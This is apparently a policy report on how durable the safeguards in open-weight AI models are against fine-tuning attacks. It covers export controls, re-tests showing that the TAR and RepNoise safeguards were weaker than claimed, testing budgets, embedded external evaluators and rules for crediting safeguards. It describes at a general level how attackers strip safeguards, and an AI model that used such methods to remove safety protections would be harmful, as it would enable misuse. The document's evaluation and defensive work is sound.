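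The control on weights had little practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. American developers have continued to publish large models since, including Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo.

Newer American controls have focused on computing. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

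This rule doesn't control weights, and it would do little to stop anyone from removing safeguards, because an overnight job on two chips almost certainly uses far too little computing power to count as significant under the rule. But if the rule slows Chinese developers, attackers may wait longer for a substitute, which would make a long-lasting safeguard worth more.

The remote-access rule also has advantages that a rule on published weights would lack, because the chips sit in a building whose operator has contracts with customers and can cut off their access. An official can also visit the building and count the chips.

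### Publishing without a buyer

Licensing officials begin with questions about the buyer. METI asks exporters whether the final user exists and has a clear identity, whether it has ever made weapons, why it needs the product and where it will install it. Warning signs include requests for unusual secrecy and a buyer who doesn't want the normal help with installation. A developer who posts weights online can't answer any of these questions, because the recipients include people who will download the file years later.

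METI may refuse a licence if it is uncertain about the final user. When it grants one, it can attach conditions to the exporter and get pledges from the importer. A download page can ask people to accept terms of use, but a malicious user can tick the box or get a copy from someone else, and there is no machine to inspect afterwards.

Under METI's instructions, the duty to seek consent before passing on licensed technology ends when the technology becomes public knowledge. This is sensible for ordinary technical information, since stopping one person from sending a paper that everyone can read achieves nothing. But publishing model weights is the most consequential way to transfer them, and it also ends the duty.

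A government could change the law to require a licence before publication. Each licence would then cover everyone in the world, so the government would have to assess the least trustworthy downloader as the buyer. The law would also bind only developers in the government's jurisdiction. If the United States had refused to license Ergo, for example, the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available from China.

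### Writing an exemption for tamper-resistant weights

Under American practice so far, an exemption for tamper-resistant weights would not make developers any freer to publish. It would matter only if a government controlled publication, or controlled private transfers as the diffusion rule did. A government that controlled both could add a note exempting any model whose listed dangerous ability would cost an attacker at least $10,000 to restore. Such a note seems almost as simple as the one exempting thermal cameras limited to nine frames a second.

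The filtered biology model would probably qualify if the attacker had to assemble the training data, but it would fail if the attacker already had a suitable dataset and paid only the $100 or so for computing. Its legal status could change as soon as someone posted such a dataset. The note would have to specify what data the attacker starts with, and the cautious choice is to assume they have all the data they need. Under that assumption, the filtered model would fail by a factor of about a hundred.

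"Listed dangerous ability" is also harder to define than a frame rate. The note would need to name a test and the score at which the ability counts as restored. A multiple-choice exam would set a clear legal threshold. A more realistic test would give officials better information, but it would be slower, more expensive and easier to dispute.

Developers shouldn't classify their own models under such a note. Outside tests have mostly found less durability than developers claimed, whereas a camera maker has little room for optimism about frame rate. Independent evaluation and official confirmation before export, as in the anti-tamper programme, would suit weights better.

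The note would also need to allow for attacks becoming cheaper. If a safeguard costs $1 million to remove at release and that cost halves every six months, removing it will cost $62,500 after two years. BIS could withdraw an exemption from a camera model and stop the next shipment, but withdrawing one from published weights would affect only future uploads. If the government wanted the removal cost to stay above $10,000 for two years and expected it to fall at the same rate, it would have to require a cost of at least $160,000 at release.

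Modified versions raise another problem. If the exemption covered only the exact file that the evaluators tested, a company that fine-tuned the model for Portuguese legal documents would need a new evaluation before sharing the result abroad. Exempting every modified version, however, would include those with their safeguards removed. A workable compromise might be to exempt modified versions that still pass a quick test of their safeguards, which would catch accidental damage. The note would also have to keep stripped copies under control even after someone posts them publicly, which officials would struggle to enforce against an anonymous person in another country.

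The hardware precedents fit much better when a developer sends weights privately to a named customer, such as a foreign hospital that needs to keep patient records on its own machines. The export licence could limit who has access, require the hospital to report a theft and allow inspections. A safeguard that took a thief several months to remove would give the developer and the authorities time to discover the theft and warn others. A government could reasonably still require a licence but drop one or two of its conditions in return for such a safeguard, much as METI dropped one consent procedure for machines with a relocation detector.

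## How an outside body can test a durability claim

A government that drops a licence condition because a safeguard is expected to take months to remove is relying on someone's test of that safeguard. Such tests can go badly wrong even when the testers are honest. The best-documented examples are the original tests of TAR and RepNoise, which Qi and colleagues from Princeton and Google repeated.

### The same attack, five times

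TAR's developers wanted to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, on which guessing scores 25 per cent because each question has four options. The original model scored about 71 per cent and the protected version about 25.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks on the protected model. The developers had reported that two of these achieved nothing and that the third brought the score back to only about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues used the same software and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples differently for each of five runs. The developers' software had presented the examples in the same order every time, apparently by accident. For each attack, the best of the five runs raised the score above 60 per cent, close to that of the unprotected model.

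As with RepNoise, the figures from TAR's developers fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers hadn't misreported anything. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, so all five together took no more training than one of the 5,000-step attacks that the developers said TAR could survive.

### Other ways to flatter a safeguard

A safeguard can also look stronger than it is when the software used to attack it is flawed. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own fine-tuning programs with a widely used one, the attacks generally became more reliable, and RepNoise offered no more protection than the ordinary model. The RepNoise developers' program had mistakenly trained the model partly on the blank filler used to pad out short examples.

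TAR's developers tried 28 attacks, but 20 of them applied the same approach to the same data with different settings. A small change outside the range they had tried made the attack succeed far more consistently, without noticeably more computing.

The safeguard's developers reported the average result across all 28 attacks. They had found that one cheap and common kind of fine-tuning largely broke the safeguard, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. Suppose a model scores 25 per cent after each of the other 26 attacks and 65 per cent after each of those two. The average is just under 28 per cent, which looks like a success, even though anyone who uses either of the two attacks will defeat the safeguard.

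The first version of TAR also looked safer than it was because of how testers asked the questions. It scored near 25 per cent when they checked only which answer letter the model ranked highest. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its written answers, it scored above 45 per cent without any attack.

The developers released a second version that no longer had this problem, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. It scored about 5 per cent on school mathematics problems, down from 74 for the original model, while its score on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 66 to 55. A tester who used only that exam would have noticed some damage but missed the collapse in mathematics. The second version also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, 32 per cent in one test, up from 22.

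These results come from models with 7 and 8 billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. Two studies support the general lesson. Hossain and colleagues defeated the safeguards of all 21 models in TamperBench once they searched over attack settings, and harmfulness rose in all 72 runs in which Zloczower and colleagues attacked a defended model. Neither team tested the largest open-weight models of 2026.

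### Writing a claim that can fail

An outside body can test a durability claim only if the claim is specific. For example, a developer could claim that a person with ordinary fine-tuning skills, public data and $1,000 of computing can't raise a model above 60 per cent on a named biology test while keeping at least 90 per cent of its general ability. One successful attack would refute that claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside evaluation this way, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo is an evaluation company concerned mainly with AI systems that deceive their developers, but the approach suits durability at least as well.

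The developer and the tester should agree on the threat model and the definition of failure before the first attack. Otherwise the developer can see the model reach 62 per cent and then set the dangerous level at 70.

An outside body should not let a threat model exclude an attack that the attacker it describes could easily use. For example, TAR's developers could have made their claim more accurate by excluding the fine-tuning that broke their safeguard, but the claim would then have been nearly useless because attackers would still have used that kind of fine-tuning.

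A tester should use more than one measure to decide whether a safeguard has failed. In TamperBench, rises in the main harmfulness score correlated only moderately with rises in three others, at 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. To test for dangerous knowledge, a tester could give the model a quiz and also have specialists mark its written answers, then count the safeguard as removed if the model passes either test.

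If a developer claims that a model lacks some knowledge, and that the knowledge isn't just suppressed, an outside body should also test whether fine-tuning on harmless text brings it back. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's biology score also largely recovered after training on text that its developers had never wanted the model to forget. Harmless text can't teach a model the missing facts, so they must still have been there. The filtered biology model did better on a similar test, in which fine-tuning on encyclopedia text didn't increase its hazardous knowledge.

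### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that works in one run out of five has about a one in three chance of failing five runs in a row. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once needs 14 runs.

The tester should report the worst result for the safeguard, as Qi and colleagues recommend, because the attacker will keep the best copy. The success rate is also worth reporting. If each run costs $100 and one in five works, the attacker should expect to spend about $500. That figure is more useful to a reviewer than the cost of one run or the fact that most runs fail.

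### Raising the budget

Zloczower and colleagues recall advice that Nicholas Carlini and others gave in 2019 to people testing defences against a different kind of attack on AI. Testers should plot the attack's success against the effort it uses, then check that doubling the effort doesn't make it more successful. Carlini and others argued that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

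The doubling check is useful but can mislead if the tester stops too soon. Here are invented results for a safeguard on a model that scored 71 per cent before its developer added protection:

| Computing budget for each run | Highest score in 14 runs |
|---|---|
| $10 | 26% |
| $20 | 26% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $1,000 | 58% |
| $10,000 | 67% |

A tester should keep raising the training budget until the result has stopped changing and the budget is well above what the attacker in the claim could spend. Suppose a safeguard fails somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000 of training. Doubling the budget from $10 to $20 would change nothing, and a tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the safeguard holds. Some defences may behave like this, because they aim to put the model on a plateau where early training makes little progress, and longer training can move it off the plateau.

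If the tester publishes the whole table, or plots it as a curve, a reviewer worried about hobbyists can look at the result for $100, and one worried about organised crime can look at the result for $10,000. If the tester publishes only a pass at $1,000, neither can tell that the model was two points from failing.

The tester should run the same attack on an unprotected version of the model, because the safeguard's contribution is the difference between the two results. The comparison also reveals whether the attack is too weak to be a useful test. If it can't make even the unprotected model comply with harmful requests, its failure against the protected model is no evidence that the safeguard works.

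Separate training runs at each attack budget give a more accurate curve than copies of the model saved during a single long run. Zloczower and colleagues used saved copies, and they warn that the early ones understate what a short attack can do. They had planned the training schedule for the full run, so it started gently, whereas an attacker with a small budget would plan for a short run. Separate runs add little training: fourteen runs at each of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps take about 155,000 steps, only 11 per cent more than the 14 longest runs alone.

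Each attack would cost roughly $1,550 at the price of the heaviest attack on the filtered biology model, which was about $100 for 10,000 steps. Twenty attacks would cost about $31,000. Testing one of the largest open models would cost far more, though probably still a small amount compared with the cost of training it. The tester also has to choose which twenty attacks to run. Casper and colleagues say that trying every variation is too expensive and that nobody yet knows which attacks a test needs. Most tests also cover only fine-tuning, although there are other ways to alter a model.

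### Testers who study the defence

Qi and colleagues looked into why some attacks on TAR had failed, found what the defence seemed to depend on, and designed an attack that avoided the difficulty. The new attack recovered most of the lost biology score much more reliably, using about the same amount of computing.

An outside tester should receive a full description of the safeguard and enough time to design attacks against it. Some real attackers won't have the description, but many developers publish their methods, and an attacker who has the weights can study them for years.

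The tester should also keep some questions and some attacks secret. In RepNoise's original test, about 75 per cent of the test questions also appeared in the data the developers used to train the defence and to attack it, so the result was weak evidence of how the model would handle new requests. Casper and colleagues worry that poor tests will encourage developers to build superficial safeguards that pass them. Secret attacks don't stay secret for long once developers see the results, so the tester would have to replace some of them regularly.

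### Who runs the attacks

The developer has the weights, the computers and the best understanding of the safeguard, so its own tests will probably always use the most computing power. But it also has a product to release, and even an honest team that wants a safeguard to work can easily stop testing after the first encouraging result.

An outsider can check the developer's method without running the attacks. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its review of OpenAI's method for gpt-oss. A reviewer might well notice that 20 of 28 attacks are nearly the same, but would have to rerun an attack to discover that it works on the third try.

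Outside evaluators have usually had little time to test durability claims. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The main problem for the risks Apollo studies is that this is too late, since those risks can arise earlier in development. The finished model is the right one to test for durability because it is what attackers will download, but testers need more time with it before release. A tester who has a week can't design attacks against an unfamiliar defence and run each of them 14 times.

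In autumn 2026, two companies gave outsiders longer access. These arrangements are the best evidence of what a leading developer will accept, although neither covered safeguards in open weights and Anthropic doesn't publish weights.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic can't veto them, which is the main point of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

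Those redactions were extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

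A British parliamentary committee asked about the missing evidence. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but declined to give the committee the full report.

Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. In a March review of one of Anthropic's own risk reports, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and publicly assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. This arrangement would also suit a durability report, because readers who can't see the removed passages would at least learn whether an independent reviewer thought the removals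 were reasonable.

OpenAI made agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that they publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has a defined task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam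 Altman, promised in September.

For a durability test, delaying publication could be worse than redacting the report. If the tester's report appears a month after the weights, it can't affect the decision to release them. The contract should therefore guarantee that whoever approves the release sees the full report first. A company could reasonably redact how it trained the model, but it should have no right to redact the threat model, the budgets, the number of runs, the worst result or the list of attacks that the tester wanted to try but couldn't.

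### Independence

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR still fails a reasonable standard of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

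The last objection is serious for a closed model but much weaker once a developer publishes the weights. Nobody can then revoke a tester's access, and a rival team can repeat the whole test. Qi and colleagues could re-test TAR without a contract because its developers had published the protected model and their code. An evaluator who passes a weak safeguard therefore risks public embarrassment, which should encourage some care. But the correction comes after the release, when it is little help except to the next reviewer.

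A government institute doesn't need the developer's money or goodwill to keep operating, and its staff may have access to secret information about what would help someone build a weapon. The British and American institutes already test open-weight models after release. They can also work alongside private evaluators before release, as OpenAI described for its o3 model in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). But an institute still needs the company's permission to test unreleased weights unless the law grants it access, and a government that wants its country's models to succeed isn't neutral either.

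The fourth option is to offer a prize to anyone who can remove the safeguard. This brings in more people and stranger ideas than any single team would have. If a $50,000 prize goes unclaimed for three months, that is some evidence that removal isn't easy, though an attacker who could earn more by keeping quiet wouldn't claim it. Giving hundreds of strangers the weights is close to releasing them, so before release contestants would have to work through a hosted fine-tuning service, which limits the attacks they can try. Paying people to restore knowledge of biological weapons would also be unwise, but a developer could apply the same safeguard to a harmless subject and ask contestants to restore that instead.

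None of these methods is enough alone. If a model would be very dangerous without its safeguards, the developer should run the full set of tests and publish the curves, and an outside team that the developer didn't choose should rerun a sample and add its own attacks. A prize makes most sense after release, as a cheap way to learn that an earlier result was too optimistic.

### What accredited laboratories add

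Manufacturers usually pay for the tests on their own products, and certification schemes have long dealt with this conflict of interest, usually by splitting the work. For cryptographic modules under FIPS 140-3, the manufacturer hires a private laboratory whose competence an accreditation body has checked. The laboratory sends its results to a programme run by the American and Canadian governments, where officials decide whether to issue a certificate. The Common Criteria scheme for chips divides the work in a similar way. A laboratory that passes everything may please its customers, but officials can reject its reports and it could lose its accreditation.

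Accreditors check laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Its requirements include acting impartially, using suitable methods, estimating measurement uncertainty, and comparing results with other laboratories where possible.

That last requirement would be easy to adapt. An accreditor could send every applicant the same protected model, with a weakness the accreditor already knows about, and see who finds it. The 2024 version of TAR would be suitable for the first round. A laboratory that reports a biology score of 25 per cent after its attacks has missed the weakness and isn't ready to test newer safeguards. Later rounds would need new examples, because applicants could look up the answer.

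Formal accreditation is probably some way off. Accreditors check whether a laboratory can carry out particular methods, and Casper and colleagues noted in March 2026 that tampering tests had no standard procedure yet. TamperBench is a start, since its developers have published the attacks and scoring as software that others can run and extend. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

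Certification also continues after the first test. UL's inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that a manufacturer is still making the product the laboratory tested. A model doesn't need these visits because a checksum shows whether the file has changed. But the attacks change, so follow-up for a model would mean rerunning the test with the latest attacks, perhaps every few months, and correcting the published curve when the safeguard does worse.

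### When every attack fails

A tester can disprove a durability claim with one successful attack, but failed attacks are only weak evidence for it. If an attack fails 14 times out of 14, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it works less than about one time in five. That result doesn't cover attacks the tester didn't think of, such as the workaround that defeated SpecDef. The tester should therefore certify that the safeguard withstood specific attacks up to a specific budget, but not how long removal takes, because nobody has measured that.

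A test before release also requires access to weights that the company doesn't want stolen. If the tester takes a copy away, the weights could be stolen from there too. Testing on the company's premises is safer, but the company supplies the computers and may be able to watch the tester's secret attacks. The tester could save those attacks for the last few days of testing, or both sides could use a secure site that belongs to neither, which a government institute might provide.

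The outside body also has to decide how much to publish, because a detailed account of a successful attack on a dangerous model would save the next attacker most of the work. Qi and colleagues released their code and exact settings, which did little harm because the models were small and already weak. Zloczower and colleagues planned to release their code but not the attacked models.

Software researchers customarily tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish the details once a fix is available. For open weights, this works only before release, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguard or decide not to release the model. After release, no fix can reach the copies people already have, so waiting doesn't make it any safer to publish the details.

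If a tester finds a cheaper way to remove a safeguard and keeps the whole result secret, officials and companies will go on trusting a safeguard that no longer works. The tester could publish the new cost of removal and give the details only to the developer, the responsible authority and other laboratories that need to repeat the attack. Attackers will still learn from the published cost that a cheaper method exists, and some will look for it.

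## Rules for giving credit, compared on one case

Even after a good test, a reviewer has to decide how much credit to give the result. The reviewer could use at least five rules, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model called Kestrel. The model and all of its numbers are imaginary:

- A version of Kestrel without safeguards scores 62 out of 100 on a test of practical help with biological weapons. The company rates any score of 60 or more as "high" and publishes only models rated "moderate" or lower.
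- With its safeguard, Kestrel scores 35.
- An outside laboratory attacked the safeguard as one skilled person might, with public data, a few weeks and up to $10,000 of computing per run. No run raised the score above 40.
- The laboratory tested no larger budget. The company guesses that a well-funded group would need about six months to remove the safeguard, and would then publish the result.
- The best open-weight model already available scores 58 once its safeguards are gone.

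This is generous to the company. Outside testers have typically removed real safeguards for $100 or less.

### Assume that someone will remove it

Under the simplest rule, the company ignores the safeguard, rates Kestrel at 62 and does not release the weights. Nobody has to trust a durability test, which is an advantage given how misleading some of those tests have been.

Tse and colleagues recommend something close to this. In their framework, a developer can fully release a model's weights only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original. If the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, the developer offers hosted access, or gives the model to vetted researchers or approved users. So the company wouldn't have to withhold Kestrel entirely. A hospital could still use it through the company's service, though not on its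 own machines.

The main objection is still that the cost of removal makes no difference under this rule. The rule is also less absolute than it sounds, because a company has to limit what it spends on its own attack. Enough training could teach dangerous biology to almost any large model, so a company that assumed unlimited effort could publish hardly anything. If it stops at $10,000, Kestrel scores 40 and passes, and the company is in effect using a pass mark.

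### Set a pass mark

A regulator could set such a mark openly, for example by requiring a safeguard to survive $10,000 of computing per run. Kestrel would pass, so the company could publish it. Developers would know what to aim for, and an investigator could repeat the test. The rule would also fit the proposal by Özcan and colleagues to base openness on demonstrated safety.

But any single cutoff separates safeguards that protect the public about equally well. One that fails at $9,500 earns nothing, and one that fails at $10,500 earns full credit. Kestrel's laboratory also never tried spending $11,000, so a group with that much money might succeed on its first attempt.

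A fixed mark also becomes more lenient as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and one whose safeguards have been removed widens as models get larger. If the mark stays at $10,000, an attacker gets more for the same money with each generation. A regulator could raise the mark for more dangerous models, as the US military requires stronger safes for larger amounts of cash. But it would have to judge how much a score of 62 is worth to an attacker.

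### Give credit by type of attacker

A third rule gives a safeguard full credit against opportunistic attackers and little against sophisticated ones. Kestrel's safeguard would get full credit against a curious student and almost none against a state laboratory. Many users will never try to remove a safeguard, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Commey divides attackers in much the same way in his economic analysis.

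The reviewer then has to know who belongs in which class, and company frameworks are little help. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker using cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from twelve companies' frameworks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described none. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. The start-up Magic was unusually precise about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no descriptions.

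Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would prevent some easy mistakes, such as rating both a retired virologist with no programming experience and a programmer who has never been in a laboratory as "medium-skilled". Kestrel's safeguard would mainly hinder the virologist, who needs the model's help less than the programmer does.

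Zhang also summarises five tiers that the American research institute RAND defined for people trying to steal model weights. The second tier covers one proficient person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Kestrel's laboratory tested it against roughly that kind of attacker. The third tier includes criminal syndicates, and nobody has tested Kestrel against one. A company that called every attacker less capable than a state "opportunistic" would be claiming credit well beyond its evidence.

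### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Two classes are also crude because people differ in how long they will persist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to grade credit more finely. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hosted assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, and it covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Such a novice could still have almost three times what Kestrel's laboratory spent on any one run.

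The developer asks experts to write requests that someone following a particular route to harm would need to make. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. An answer earns full marks only if it is as helpful as the one the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer records how long each member takes to get each further request answered. When a member does something that would normally lead to a ban, the developer adds the time a real user would need to open a new account, as measured by a separate team.

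This produces a curve, *E*(*r*), the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The developer combines it with estimates of how people behave. The expected harm in a year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people will invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Without safeguards, someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*r*) longer, so the new chance of success, *s*, follows from

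*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*)

Harm falls because some people give up before they get that far. The developer then subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist, which leaves the harm that the assistant adds.

This simplified example uses made-up numbers. Twenty people a year make a serious attempt. Each needs answers to 300 requests, at five a day, and those who get all the answers have a 1 per cent chance of success. The safeguards add 90 days to the time it takes to get them.

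| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Successful attacks per century | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.2 | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 25% | 5 | 4.8 |
| Hosted assistant with safeguards | 150 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The safeguards remove 94 per cent of the added risk. If the developer accepts at most one added attack per century, it can offer the hosted assistant but not the version without safeguards.

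The red team keeps working after the launch, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a method that completely defeats the safeguards suddenly appeared. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit because novices still needed time to use the method, so a correction within a month was fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and the whole calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The calculation is still useful because a critic can dispute a particular input, such as the share of people who would persist for 150 days, instead of arguing about whether the safeguards are "sufficient".

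### Which steps survive open release

Much of the measurement still works for open weights, but the promises about what the developer will do afterwards mostly don't.

| Step in the hosted safety case | After open release |
|---|---|
| Experts describe the route to harm and write the requests | Still works |
| Experts estimate the risk without safeguards | Still works |
| A red team measures the effort of evasion | Still works if the team can also fine-tune the model |
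| The developer adds time for bans and identity checks | No longer applies |
| The developer treats each attempt as independent | Fails once someone shares a stripped copy |
| Testing continues after launch | Still works, but only as a warning |
| The developer corrects weaknesses within a month | Impossible for copies already downloaded |
| The developer keeps the safeguards in place | Fails |

The last step is essential to the hosted case. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by saying that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, but that is plainly false for a downloadable model.

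Releasing the weights also changes how much effort an attacker needs over time. Someone attacking a hosted model has to keep evading its safeguards while the developer bans accounts and repairs weaknesses every day. With open weights, an attacker removes the safeguard once and later requests take no extra effort. Someone who downloads a copy with the safeguard already removed only has to find it.

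Suppose Kestrel adds 0.3 attacks per century until someone publishes a stripped copy, as the hosted assistant did. After that, a novice needs about 61 days instead of 150, and Kestrel adds 4.8. If the copy appears after six months, the value of the safeguard depends on how long Kestrel remains more dangerous than other open models:

| Time until an equally dangerous open model appears | Average added attacks per century until then | Risk removed by the safeguard |
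|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 | 94% |
| 1 year | 2.6 | 47% |
| 3 years | 4.1 | 16% |

Kestrel stays within the limit of one added attack per century only if a substitute arrives within about seven months. The calculation slightly understates the safeguard's value, since people who download the stripped copy on the first day still need two months to use it, but this doesn't change the main result. A safeguard that would get 94 per cent credit on a hosted model may get 16 per cent on an open one, even if it is just as hard to evade on the first day.

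A developer adapting this safety case for open weights therefore has to replace the promise to fix problems with a forecast showing that the total harm stays acceptable after the safeguard fails, for as long as the model is unusually dangerous. Society can still improve its defences during that time. Clymer and colleagues note that such improvements would lower an attack's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack, both of which are already in their formula.

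### Give the credit an end date

Credit could also expire unless someone renews it. Computer security offers two precedents.

The first is the retirement of encryption methods. NIST plans for changes because people find ways to break existing methods and because computers get more powerful (NIST, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to retire several widely used methods that a large enough quantum computer could break, although nobody had yet built one. The plan would deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (Regenscheid, NIST slides, 2026). Federal agencies could keep using some deprecated methods while they move to new ones (Mondaq, *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*). The plan was still a draft in 2026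 (NIST, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

The second is the certificate that a website uses to prove its identity. Browsers warn users away from a site whose certificate has expired. Rules that browser makers and certificate issuers adopted in 2025 reduce the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 days in 2029. A short life limits how long a thief can use a stolen certificate and makes website owners prove regularly that they still control the site.

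Both systems work because someone can act when the date arrives. An agency installs new encryption, and a browser rejects the old certificate. The owner of a weak safe can likewise buy a better one. But if Kestrel's credit runs out in June, every copy already downloaded will still work in July. Hosting sites and cautious companies could refuse to carry or use a model with expired approval, but the people the safeguard was meant to stop would ignore the date.

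Encryption offers a closer parallel. Moody and colleagues describe a threat called "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary copies encrypted data today and waits for a computer that can decrypt it. Suppose a government sends a message that must stay secret until 2045, and an adversary copies it and breaks the encryption in 2038. Retiring the encryption method in 2035 protects later messages but not that one. The sender had to consider, before sending it, whether the encryption would hold until 2045.

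A company releasing weights is in the same position, so it has to forecast the expiry date before release. Suppose defenders need 12 months to introduce stricter screening of DNA orders. If the company trusts its guess that Kestrel's safeguard will last six months, it could hold the weights for six months and rely on the safeguard for the other six. If similar guesses have been wrong by a factor of three, it should count on only two months from the safeguard and hold the weights for ten.

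This is a sensible way to use uncertain information, but it needs a forecast that nobody yet knows how to make well, and the laboratory's tests up to $10,000 don't supply one.

Expiry is easier to apply to later releases. A regulator could approve a type of safeguard for a year, then require new tests before any developer relied on it again. If someone broke Kestrel's safeguard in March, the company couldn't use the same one to justify releasing Kestrel 2 in May. The regulator could also use NIST's stages, giving a weakened method reduced credit for a while before giving it none.

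If ten developers used the same approved method, one new attack might remove the safeguards from all ten models. The regulator could block an eleventh release but could do nothing about the ten models already released. It should therefore give less credit to a method that many dangerous models already share, even if the method has passed every test so far.

### Compare with what is already available

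Under the fifth rule, the company counts only the danger Kestrel adds beyond that of existing open models. Kestrel scores 62 without its safeguard and the best existing open model scores 58, so the company could argue that even a complete failure of the safeguard would change little. If attackers would switch to a nearly identical model, withholding Kestrel would deprive the public of its benefits and add almost no safety.

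Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how easy they are to use. Thinking Machines found that its Inkling models didn't advance dangerous capabilities compared with other open models, but treated this finding as important "but not sufficient". It also considered whether features such as easier customisation might make harmful abilities easier to use. If Kestrel ran on a laptop and the alternative needed a room full of chips, the four-point difference in scores would be a poor measure of what Kestrel added.

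The larger worry is risk creep, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares to boiling a frog. Three releases that each add four points would take the best available model from 58 to 70 without anyone deciding that 70 is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) rejects judging open releases against earlier open releases, calling the practice "a slippery slope".

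Some companies have tried to limit this. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that allows weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. According to the same account, Anthropic measured initial risk against a fixed 2023 baseline. A regulator could combine the two ideas by allowing comparisons only below a fixed ceiling.

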